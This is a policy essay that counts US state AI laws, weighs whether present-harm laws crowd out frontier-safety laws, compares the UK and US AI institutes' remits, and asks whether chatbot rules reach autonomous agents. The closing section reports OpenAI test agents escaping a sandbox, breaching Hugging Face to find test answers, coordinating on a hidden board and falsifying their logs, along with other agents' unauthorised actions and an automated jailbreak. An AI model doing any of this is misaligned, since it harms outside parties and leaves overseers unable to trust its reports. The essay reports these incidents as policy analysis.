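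## Counting AI laws by the risk they address

Very few of the AI laws that American states pass address frontier safety. States enacted 144 AI-related laws in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a year-end review by a firm that tracks legislation for clients. Of these, 67 dealt with deepfakes and only two, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with frontier safety. These numbers depend on what counts as an AI law, and they would probably be lopsided even if the two kinds of law had no effect on each other, so they don't prove that laws on present harms crowd out frontier laws.

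### What goes into a count

MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) defines AI laws broadly, including those on task forces, budget items, self-driving vehicles and facial recognition as well as generative AI. It lists a Mississippi law on an AI study group and a California law requiring food delivery apps to let customers reach a human being. The California law counts as one law, just as SB 53 does.

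Narrower definitions give much smaller totals. The Future of Privacy Forum looked for laws that shape how companies develop and deploy AI, and found 27 in 14 states from 2023 to 2025.

The mix of subjects also differs between AI bills and AI laws. MultiState counted 1,208 AI bills in 2025, and states enacted 12 per cent of them. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* sorted the bills introduced that year by theme and found that the most common was government's own use and oversight of AI, with 223 bills. Only 22 of the laws MultiState counted were purely about government use, a third as many as dealt with deepfakes. The two sources' categories do not match exactly, but the contrast suggests that deepfake bills pass unusually easily.

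Then someone has to decide whether a law can count under more than one risk. MultiState's four categories add up to exactly 144, so it seems to have put each law in just one:

- 67 laws on deepfakes (46.5 per cent)
- 28 that place duties on private developers or deployers (19 per cent)
- 27 that place no duties on anyone (19 per cent)
- 22 that place duties only on public bodies (15 per cent)

These categories mix subjects with types of duty. At least two of the laws in the private-duties group also concern sexual deepfakes, including a Texas law that requires age checks on websites for making them. If the laws were sorted by subject alone, deepfakes would account for about 48 per cent. Texas's general AI law is harder to place because it bans using AI to encourage self-harm, infringe constitutional rights or discriminate on purpose. Anyone counting by risk must either choose one of these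 or count the law several times.

### Why the totals for 2025 differ

In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues counted 159 AI laws for New York University's Center on Technology Policy. The trade group CCIA put the number at 131 in *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025).

CCIA's total of 131 is the lowest mainly because it stops in the middle of the year. CCIA published it in November 2025 but took the data from a list that the National Conference of State Legislatures had last updated on 10 July, so it leaves out the RAISE Act and everything Newsom signed that autumn. At about the same date, CCIA's total was higher than the New York University count, which Brennen later reported was 121 on 1 July 2025. In November 2026, Broadband Breakfast was still giving 131 as the number for 2025, without mentioning the cut-off.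 Anyone who used CCIA's data to calculate the share of frontier laws would get zero, because neither frontier law existed in July.

Some laws on that list may also have little to do with AI. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* describes a recount of the same organisation's database, in which nearly 400 of 1,500 bills turned out not to concern AI. After removing them, the UC Davis researchers found 175 laws from 2020 to 2025, whereas MultiState counts 243 for 2024 and 2025 alone.

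The gap of 15 between MultiState and New York University is harder to explain. MultiState's broad definition should give it the higher total, especially since Brennen and colleagues put the 37 laws on data centres in a separate category. Differences in bookkeeping may explain part of the gap. MultiState counts a pair of matching New York bills, one from each chamber, as a single law, and it assigns two Virginia laws signed in 2024 to the 2025 session. A full explanation would require comparing the two lists law by law.

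| Count | Period | Laws | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | All of 2025 | 144 | Anything "AI-related", including task forces and self-driving vehicles |
| Brennen and colleagues | All of 2025 | 159 | AI laws, without data-centre laws |
| CCIA | 2025, to 10 July | 131 | The National Conference of State Legislatures' list |
| UC Davis | 2020–2025 | 175 | The same organisation's database, without bills unrelated to AI |
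| Future of Privacy Forum | 2023–2025 | 27 | Laws that shape how companies develop and deploy AI |

### The frontier share in 2025 and 2026

The two frontier laws are 1.4 per cent of MultiState's full-year total of 144 and 1.3 per cent of New York University's 159, so the choice of total hardly affects their share. The choice of category matters much more, because the two laws make up 7 per cent of the 28 that bind private developers or deployers, if both belong to that group.

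The more useful figure depends on how crowding-out is supposed to work. If harm-based laws use up legislators' time, all 144 are relevant, because even a bill that creates a task force needs a hearing and a vote. If they provoke a backlash from companies, the 28 are a better comparison, because a law that punishes a student for sharing fake nudes places no requirements on AI developers.

The counts are also so small that a single law can change the shares substantially. MultiState's November list named the 26 private-sector laws enacted by then. Nine concerned health care, five concerned chatbots, and only one, SB 53, was a frontier law, so frontier laws made up 4 per cent of the total. That share nearly doubled in December, when Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act.

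The share fell to zero in the first half of 2026, when no state enacted a full frontier law. Illinois legislators had passed one that was awaiting signature, and Connecticut had adopted one part of such a law, protection for whistleblowers. Of the 109 new AI laws Brennen counted by 1 July, 14 (13 per cent) concerned companion chatbots, up from two in all of 2025.

No later count covers all the states, but at least four more laws followed: California's SB 1119 on chatbots and children, its two laws on AI audits, and New York's October chatbot law. They bring the year's total of companion chatbot laws to at least 16.

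Chatbot laws multiplied while frontier laws stalled, which could reflect crowding-out, but the legislatures at work also changed between 2025 and 2026. Texas, North Dakota, Nevada and Montana, which hold no regular session in even-numbered years, had passed 35 of the 131 laws in CCIA's table, more than a quarter. The calendar alone might therefore have produced a larger fall than the one from 121 laws to 109 over the same months. Federal pressure on the states spared child safety, so it may also have steered them towards chatbots.

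### What federal documents mention

Federal texts give a very different picture. The largest study of them relies on AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Arnold, Schiff and colleagues write in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* that the archive includes laws, regulations and standards that deal directly and substantively with AI. It generally leaves out older laws that merely apply to AI. For example, it excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but would include a regulation applying that Act to discriminatory software. The archive therefore understates how much law protects people against discrimination by AI.

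AGORA's staff split very long laws into separate documents, one for each distinct passage on AI. One person reads each document and decides which of 77 labels apply, and a second person reviews those choices. In a test on 21 documents, two separate pairs of readers mostly agreed, with an average score of 0.83 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement and where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores for individual labels ranged from 0.43 to 1.

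*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents from the archive whose last major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It uses classifications by Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, which had scored each document on 24 kinds of risk. A document got 1 if it did not mention the risk and 2 if it mentioned it briefly without describing any way to govern it. A score of 3 required clear measures and procedures, usually a paragraph or more. The table shows some of the results.

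| Risk | Documents mentioning it (score 2 or 3) | Share of 684 | Documents with detailed measures (score 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
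| Overreliance on AI, including emotional dependence | 82 | 12.0% | 24 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Interactions among several AI agents | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |

These categories overlap, unlike MultiState's. The average document mentions almost four of the 24 risks, so the shares add up to far more than 100 per cent.

Federal documents mention weapons and cyberattacks more often than discrimination, which suggests that present harms have not monopolised official attention. The main reason is probably that so many of the documents come from defence legislation. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* covers the archive's 147 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 were passages from the annual acts that authorise military spending, and the other 36 came from 19 laws. In the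 second part of its analysis, the Observatory found that security was the most common risk in these documents, and that most of them commissioned studies or supported AI projects and placed few firm requirements on AI systems. One, for example, orders a pilot programme on using AI to manage aerial refuelling.

These documents have little in common with a rule on frontier AI. A passage requiring the Pentagon to protect its software from hackers counts towards the 332 on security, but it imposes no duty on the companies that build the most capable models. One of the enacted texts that Hung and colleagues cite creates a fellowship in river and flood research at the National Weather Service and lists machine learning as a possible topic.

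The study also counts proposals and enacted laws equally. This is a serious drawback for testing crowding-out, because the claim is about which proposals become law. If Congress passed many chatbot laws instead of ten bills on engineered viruses, the ten failed bills would still raise the figure for weapons. Hung and colleagues state that they mostly measure "documentary attention".

### Mislabelled risks and a generous classifier

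The figures for fraud and for weapons need checking, because the study's appendix appears to swap their definitions. It describes the fraud category as covering malware and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and the cyberattacks and weapons category as covering scams, blackmail and sexual images. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the official version of the list, pairs each name with the matching definition.

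The simplest explanation is that the names and counts are right and someone pasted the definitions in the wrong order. But an earlier version of the list numbered the two risks the other way round, so the mix-up may go back to the scoring. If so, the counts are swapped too, and 160 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks, not 112. Either number is higher than the 87 for discrimination.

The scoring itself is a larger source of doubt. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the language model tends to credit a document with covering a risk when the text only contains language about governance. According to CSET, the researchers chose the model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. A systematic check of its accuracy was still under way when they published their map of the results. The bias probably inflates vague categories the most. It could reverse the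 order of weapons and discrimination, at 112 documents against 87, but only if it inflated one count much more than the other. Fewer than nine documents may actually cover interacting agents.

The list of 24 risks also doesn't separate present harms from catastrophic ones. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that experts surveyed by the same MIT group gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The survey defined such an outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Most of the list is catastrophic by that standard, but SB 53's definition, which requires a single incident and particular behaviour by a model, would fit only a few of the risks. A researcher who wants to compare the two kinds of risk has to decide which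 ones count as catastrophic, and that decision can change the result.

The lowest rows are the most informative about crowding-out. Hung and colleagues warn that laws aimed at "old" risks may not address the "new" ones that follow, and their clearest example is interacting agents. Lawmakers may have neglected agents because they were focused on deepfakes, but it is at least as likely that they had not yet seen agents do much damage, since the data end six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

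### Why a small share proves little

States would pass many more deepfake laws than frontier laws even if the two never competed. Each state has its own criminal code, so an Ohio ban on fake sexual images doesn't protect a victim in Iowa. A frontier law also benefits people in other states, because anyone in Iowa can read the safety frameworks published under California's SB 53. Once California and New York had passed frontier laws, a third state had less reason to copy them than a thirtieth state had to ban deepfakes. The country may need roughly fifty deepfake laws and two frontier laws.

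The share of AI laws that address frontier risks can also fall even if other laws displace none of them. States enacted 99 AI laws in 2024, none of them a frontier law, and 144 in 2025, including two frontier laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The numbers of frontier laws and other AI laws both rose. If legislatures had passed another hundred deepfake laws in 2025, the frontier share would have dropped below 1 per cent with both frontier laws still in force.

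Another problem is that MultiState's total weights all laws equally. The RAISE Act, which created a new supervisory office, counts the same as an Oregon law that bars software from using the title "nurse."

### The most active states

MultiState also keeps a longer record of 271 major state AI actions over several years, including regulations and executive orders as well as laws. California leads with 38, followed by Texas with 16, Illinois and New York with 15 each, and Utah with 14. The three states that have gone furthest on frontier safety are all in this top five. California and New York have enacted frontier safety laws, and Illinois's legislature has passed one. The chance that three states picked at random would all be in the top five is about 1 in 2,000.

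So the overlap is not due to chance, and it counts against the strongest form of crowding-out, in which a legislature that deals with many AI harms has no capacity left for catastrophic risk. It may also mean that experience with AI bills makes a frontier law easier to pass, as the groundwork claim predicts.

But the three states also all have large populations, Democratic legislatures and long sessions, and they pass many laws on most subjects. California is home to most of the leading AI developers, which gives its legislators expertise and a reason to care. Texas has taken slightly more actions than Illinois or New York, and Utah slightly fewer, but Texas and Utah are both Republican-led and neither has a frontier law. Party control therefore predicts which of the five states have frontier laws better than the number of actions does. The tally is also slightly circular, because it presumably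 includes the frontier laws themselves. Without the RAISE Act, New York would have the same number of actions as Utah.

The ranking depends on the measure too. In CCIA's table of laws enacted by July 2025, Texas has 12, Utah and North Dakota 10 each, New York 5, California 3 and Illinois 1. The state average is 2.6. The UC Davis count of laws from 2020 to 2025 has Texas, Maryland and Georgia at the top and California outside the top ten. On these figures, two of the three states that pursued frontier laws had passed rather few other AI laws, which someone who believes in crowding-out could cite as support.

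### What a real test would need

A better test would follow the same legislatures over time, recording for each state and year how many harm-based laws the state had passed in earlier sessions and how far any frontier bill got: introduction, a committee hearing, a committee vote, passage by one chamber or enactment. Comparing each state with itself in other years would control for lasting differences such as size and party loyalty, and comparing all states within a year would control for national events such as the release of a much stronger model. If frontier bills then got less far than usual in states that had recently passed harm-based laws, that would be evidence of crowding-out, while bills getting further than usual would suggest that harm-based laws lay the groundwork for them.

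The laws should come from earlier sessions, because an energetic sponsor might push both kinds of bill in the same session. National events can still distort the result if they affect some states more than others. Brennen and colleagues think the attempted federal moratorium in 2025 spurred several Democratic-led states to pass strong AI laws, including New York's RAISE Act. A researcher who overlooked this might credit the state's earlier chatbot law for the RAISE Act.

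It also matters how far bills got, not just which ones passed, because there are so few frontier laws. Suppose 25 states had passed many harm-based laws and 25 had passed few. If there were three frontier laws, and passing them had no connection to passing harm-based laws, all three would fall in the first group about one time in eight. Dozens of bills that reached different stages would provide much more evidence than three that passed.

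Tracing individual bills would test the claim about attention more directly. A researcher would look for frontier bills that had enough support to pass but never got a hearing or a vote, in committees that spent their time on deepfakes or chatbots. The best-known failures do not fit this description, since SB 1047 reached the governor and Utah's HB 286 won a unanimous committee vote before the White House intervened. Colorado's 2025 bill to protect whistleblowers at AI developers is a better candidate, because it failed while legislators were arguing over the state's discrimination law. Committee calendars and interviews with members could show whether it ran out of time or lacked votes.

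Legislative calendars make some of these cases easier to identify. Of the 44 states in the second year of a two-year session in 2026, 23 let unfinished bills carry over from the year before, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. In the other 21, those bills died and sponsors had to start again. Lost committee time should therefore hurt bills more in those 21 states, and in states with short sessions. If frontier bills fared no worse in these states after accounting for other differences, scarce attention would be a poor explanation for their failure.

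Researchers could also compare two similar states, only one of which had passed a chatbot law. The states might, for example, have the same party in power, legislatures of similar size and comparable technology industries. But legislators in the state that passed the law may simply have cared more about AI. To avoid this problem, researchers could look for laws prompted by a local tragedy or school scandal, which can lead a legislature to act for reasons unrelated to its interest in frontier models. They could then check whether frontier bills did better or worse in the state where the incident happened.

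Neighbouring states are poorly suited to such a comparison. The UC Davis team's preliminary results suggest that states are more likely to enact AI laws when their neighbours have. If Connecticut's legislators were reacting to New York's laws, comparing the two states would not show what either would have done alone.

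## Government AI institutes: from societal harms to security

Britain and the United States each launched an AI safety institute in November 2023. The institutes test models, develop methods and advise officials, but do not regulate anyone. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and dropped bias, a present harm, from the work, while keeping research on dangers such as biological weapons. If work on present harms competes with security research for staff and money, security research should have gained from the change. If security research instead builds on that work, it should have lost useful skills or political support.

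### What Britain dropped and what it kept

Britain's institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that studied the most advanced models and looked for ways to use AI in public services. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the new AI Safety Institute took over the research on risk, while the technology department kept the work on public services.

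Ministers planned early tests in four areas, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023):

- "dual-use" capabilities, meaning those that could help an attacker, for instance in hacking or making weapons
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms, psychological effects and damage to democracy
- the strength of a system's safeguards
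- loss of control, for example if a model deceived its operators or copied itself

In early 2024, the AI Safety Institute recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its research on societal impacts. By then it had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle nevertheless said that its work "won't change", and ten days later Kyle (2025) told the House of Commons that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. The team had studied weapons and cyberattacks from the beginning, but the 2023 plan also included bias and discrimination, so the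 renaming narrowed the institute's remit.

The new remit covers some present harms as well as catastrophic risks. It includes fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and a new team works with the Home Office on such crimes. The 2023 plan had not mentioned abuse images. Ministers mostly kept deliberate harms and dropped unintended ones. Loss of control is the important exception. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that Britain could not ignore risks from the models themselves or from people who misuse them.

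Some societal research also continued. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 included a survey of about 2,000 British adults, a third of whom had used AI for emotional support or social contact in the past year. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

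The persuasion study is weaker evidence of continuity than it looks, because the 2023 plan listed persuasion under dual-use capabilities as well as societal impacts. A security institute has reason to study persuasion, since fraudsters and hostile governments could use it. The survey on emotional support is harder to explain as security work. But neither study concerns discrimination, the subject that ministers had singled out.

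### The American institute changes its tasks, then its name again

The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its original job was to develop standards for transparent, robust and reliable models, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which led to its creation, listed weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and evasion of human control as dangers of the most powerful models. The order also called for the Commerce Department to report on ways to label AI-generated content and prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

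President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In March, *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI fairness" from its agreement with the institute's research partners and asked them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. On 3 June, Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, converted the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the center would test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also examine foreign models for hidden weaknesses, help industry write voluntary standards and oppose burdensome regulation abroad.

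The table compares the subjects each government named before and after these changes. The first American column combines Biden's order with the agreement for research partners.

| Subject | UK, 2023 | UK, from February 2025 | US, before 2025 | US, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Named | Excluded as a focus | Named | Not named |
| Misinformation | Named | Not named | Labelling of AI-generated content | Only foreign influence through adversaries' systems |
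| Child safety | Not named | Sexual abuse images | Sexual abuse images | Not named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named in Kyle's letter | Named | Not named |

The American list leaves out loss of control as well as bias. The word "demonstrable" may explain why, since nobody has yet seen an AI system escape control and cause a catastrophe. Lutnick gave only examples, so CAISI could still study loss of control, and to some extent it does. NIST lists guidance from the centre on responding to incidents during model training and evaluation. But limiting an institute to proven security threats may discourage work on one of the gravest catastrophic risks as well as on societal harms.

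The centre changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, but this time little else changed. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The six tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

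Observers disagreed about the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation and speed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed that the institute had kept its core mission. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to make the centre permanent, said the old and new bodies had "many of the same functions", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Testing for weapons and hacking risks continued, which supports MacKenzie and Obernolte. Carvao is right that priorities changed, since fairness was no longer among them.

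### Japan and the international network

Japan's institute kept a broader remit. Its 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety has ten headings, including fairness, misinformation, privacy and security. The institute has also written guidance on AI incidents for policymakers and for staff at any organisation that deploys AI, from senior managers to security staff. This breadth suits an institute that advises ordinary companies on using AI, because it has to cover the problems they are likely to meet, and few of them will ever handle a model that can help design a weapon.

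The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Japan, the United States, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission, which has its own AI Office. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced. Britain coordinates the network.

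The members have since met in Seoul and issued a document on good practice in evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The new name does not commit them to a narrow list of risks, since an institute can measure discrimination as well as a model's knowledge of viruses. The name may also make it easier for countries with different priorities to keep working together.

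### Whether security research gained staff or money

The US centre's regular funding did not rise after it dropped fairness. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a federal technology fund raised the total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, but the centre has to repay the loan.

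Britain's institute has much more money. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That budget is roughly $88 million, almost six times the American total including the loan. About 100 people work there, according to a *New York Times* profile republished in The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Transformer says this is more than three times CAISI's staff, which implies that the American centre has about 30 people.

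In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the decision to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. Days earlier, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. Such incidents would have been a reason to spend more on security even if the institute had still been studying bias. Ministers were still interested in some societal effects, since the same budget package includes £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

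Both governments narrowed their AI institutes' remits in 2025, within four months of each other, but only one institute has grown. A narrow remit evidently does not attract money on its own. Neither government announced that it was moving people or funds from bias to security. Individual researchers may have switched subjects, and time spent on discrimination does leave less for viruses. But the budgets do not show that work on bias had been holding back security research.

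### What the American centre may do, and what Congress might add

CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. Government testers can examine a model before and after its public release, and developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards, or none, so that testers can see what the model can do. But no developer or federal agency has to act on the centre's findings.

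Congress has never formally authorised the centre, so a hostile administration could abolish it. A bill that would write it into law passed the House Science Committee on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year and order a study of whether the centre needs more powers or should leave NIST. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. In July he told a hearing that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "underscores the urgency" of the centre's mission.

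Obernolte and Trahan's draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised the larger sum, $100 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The draft would also have moved the centre out of NIST and had it license the private bodies that audit frontier developers. Developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor, though they would not have had to follow its recommendations.

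A Senate bill would restore one of the societal subjects that were dropped. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* describes a proposal to make the centre permanent and have NIST develop standards for detecting and watermarking AI-generated content, along with safeguards against chemical and biological threats. The bill's sponsors, two from each party, evidently do not see the two subjects as competing.

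### What the narrower remits bought

The British institute has excellent access to new models. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, a model the company had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings within six days of Anthropic's announcement. In another test, its staff asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they used an algorithm to send thousands of altered prompts until it gave them a recipe. According to the *New York Times* profile, the institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested.

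The British institute was already testing unreleased models in early 2024, when it still had a programme on societal impacts, so its narrower remit cannot be the main reason for this access. Developers have practical reasons to cooperate with a team that finds flaws they can fix. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their recent models but mentioned none found by CAISI. Some of CAISI's results may be secret, though, since its agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

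In the United States, the narrower mandate may have helped the institute survive. Trump's officials disliked both the word "safety" and research on fairness, and they kept the institute after removing both. But members of both parties and parts of the industry also wanted it to continue, so it might have survived with smaller changes.

The centre has not kept much independence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. The ban was either incomplete or temporary, because NIST's website now has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month.

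The centre has also had little influence on the decisions that matter most for catastrophic risk. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before the administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer found that CAISI's results had little effect on the decision, which depended on a struggle among senior officials, business leaders and people close to the president. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports, citing two former officials, that by November officials at the centre were reporting informally to a White House office. Some critics feared political interference, while others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more prominence and money.

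Britain's institute has also moved closer to the head of government. It is now part of the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The move does not appear to have silenced the institute, which still publishes research. The two bodies have similar remits, so their difference in influence must come from other factors, such as money, leadership or how much ministers trust their advice.

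### Whether bias belongs in a security institute

A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* objected that Britain's change risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". In the United States, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that officials were turning model safety into a matter of national security, with the secrecy that involves, and that this overshadowed privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

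These objections are about victims of discrimination, who matter whether or not research on bias helps prevent a catastrophe. But critics can also argue that research on bias and research on catastrophic risks share methods. To test whether a model rates a CV lower when the applicant's name changes, a researcher writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the name, runs each pair many times because the answers vary, and compares the scores. A colleague would use much the same procedure to test whether a model refuses to explain a toxin in English but explains it in another language.

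Societal harms and security risks also share some causes. Developers cannot easily see what a model has learned from its training data, and later training may suppress an unwanted behaviour in some situations but not in others. In its 2023 plan, the British government suggested building tools to search training data for "bias or otherwise concerning properties", which could have helped address both kinds of problem.

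The overlap is smaller in judging the results. Telling whether a recipe for a weapon would work takes specialist and often secret knowledge, whereas a university team can study hiring software without security clearance. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations related to national security. Skilled testers are also scarce. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. With perhaps 30 staff, the centre has good reason to concentrate on work that nobody else can do, but it need not avoid shared tools.

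This defence works only if someone else studies bias. Kyle wrote in his letter of February 2025 that his department was doing so through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. The challenge, a competition launched in 2023, offered up to £400,000 in grants, less than 1 per cent of what the institute now spends in a year. In July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish Kyle's old department and divide its functions, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026).

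## Whether rules written for chatbots reach autonomous agents

Legislators wrote most laws on chatbots, deepfakes and hiring software for systems that produce a reply, an image or a score for a person to read or view. Agents instead use tools to carry out tasks themselves. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The attack shows which existing rules apply to agents.

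### What changes when a system acts

The usual remedy in chatbot laws is a notice on the screen, which does little good if nobody is reading when the harm occurs. A chatbot's user sees each reply and can ignore it, but someone who asks an agent to book a holiday may see only a summary after the agent has compared flights, filled in forms and paid.

Chatbot laws protect the user, but an agent may also harm people who don't use it. A company whose server an agent attacks has accepted no terms of service and may not know that an AI system is involved.

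Harm is harder to spot in a long series of actions, because each step, such as opening a file or following a link, is harmless by itself and only the whole sequence amounts to a break-in. When several agents share what they have learned, the record of any one agent is incomplete. US federal documents on AI rarely mention interactions between agents.

An agent with tools can also harm outsiders before its release, during the developer's own tests, whereas an unreleased chatbot has few ways to do so. Developers often run those tests with some safeguards switched off to find out what the model can do.

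In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) gave agents their own category of risk, arguing that the major AI regulations predate the use of agents. They work for a firm that sells AI audits and so has an interest in finding gaps, but the timing of the EU's AI Act supports their argument. Negotiators settled the Act in December 2023, when few companies were using agents.

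### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and, without being told to attack another company, searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test.

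Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared related to hacking tests. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, cites a Reuters report that the agents also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal.

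OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR reported that about 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some had falsified parts of their activity logs. But the investigators could look at only 18 days, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. Their report therefore covers the agents' behaviour in much more detail than what OpenAI knew and when.

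Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, and Google disclosed the same of a Gemini model in September. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents also accessed a Medicare portal in Australia. According to Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, agents tested by Britain's AI Security Institute in late July took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to trick a real software developer into approving malicious code.

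### Six kinds of rule applied to the attack

The table applies the text of each rule to OpenAI's test and does not cover what regulators did. "Missing" means the test lacked something the rule depends on.

| Rule | Covered product? | Release | User | Intended purpose | Reportable incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion-chatbot duties | No | Missing | Missing | Missing: nobody offered the agents as companions | No |
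| EU high-risk tier | No | Missing | Not needed | Missing: a hacking test is not a listed use | No |
| EU transparency article | No | Missing | Missing | Missing: the agents were not meant to deal with the public | No reporting duty |
| EU systemic-risk duties | Yes, the model | Disputed | Not needed | Not needed | Probably |
| SB 53 incident reporting | Yes, the model | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Doubtful |
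| Computer-misuse and liability law | Often not needed | Often not needed | Not needed | Not needed, but human intent may matter | No general duty on the developer |

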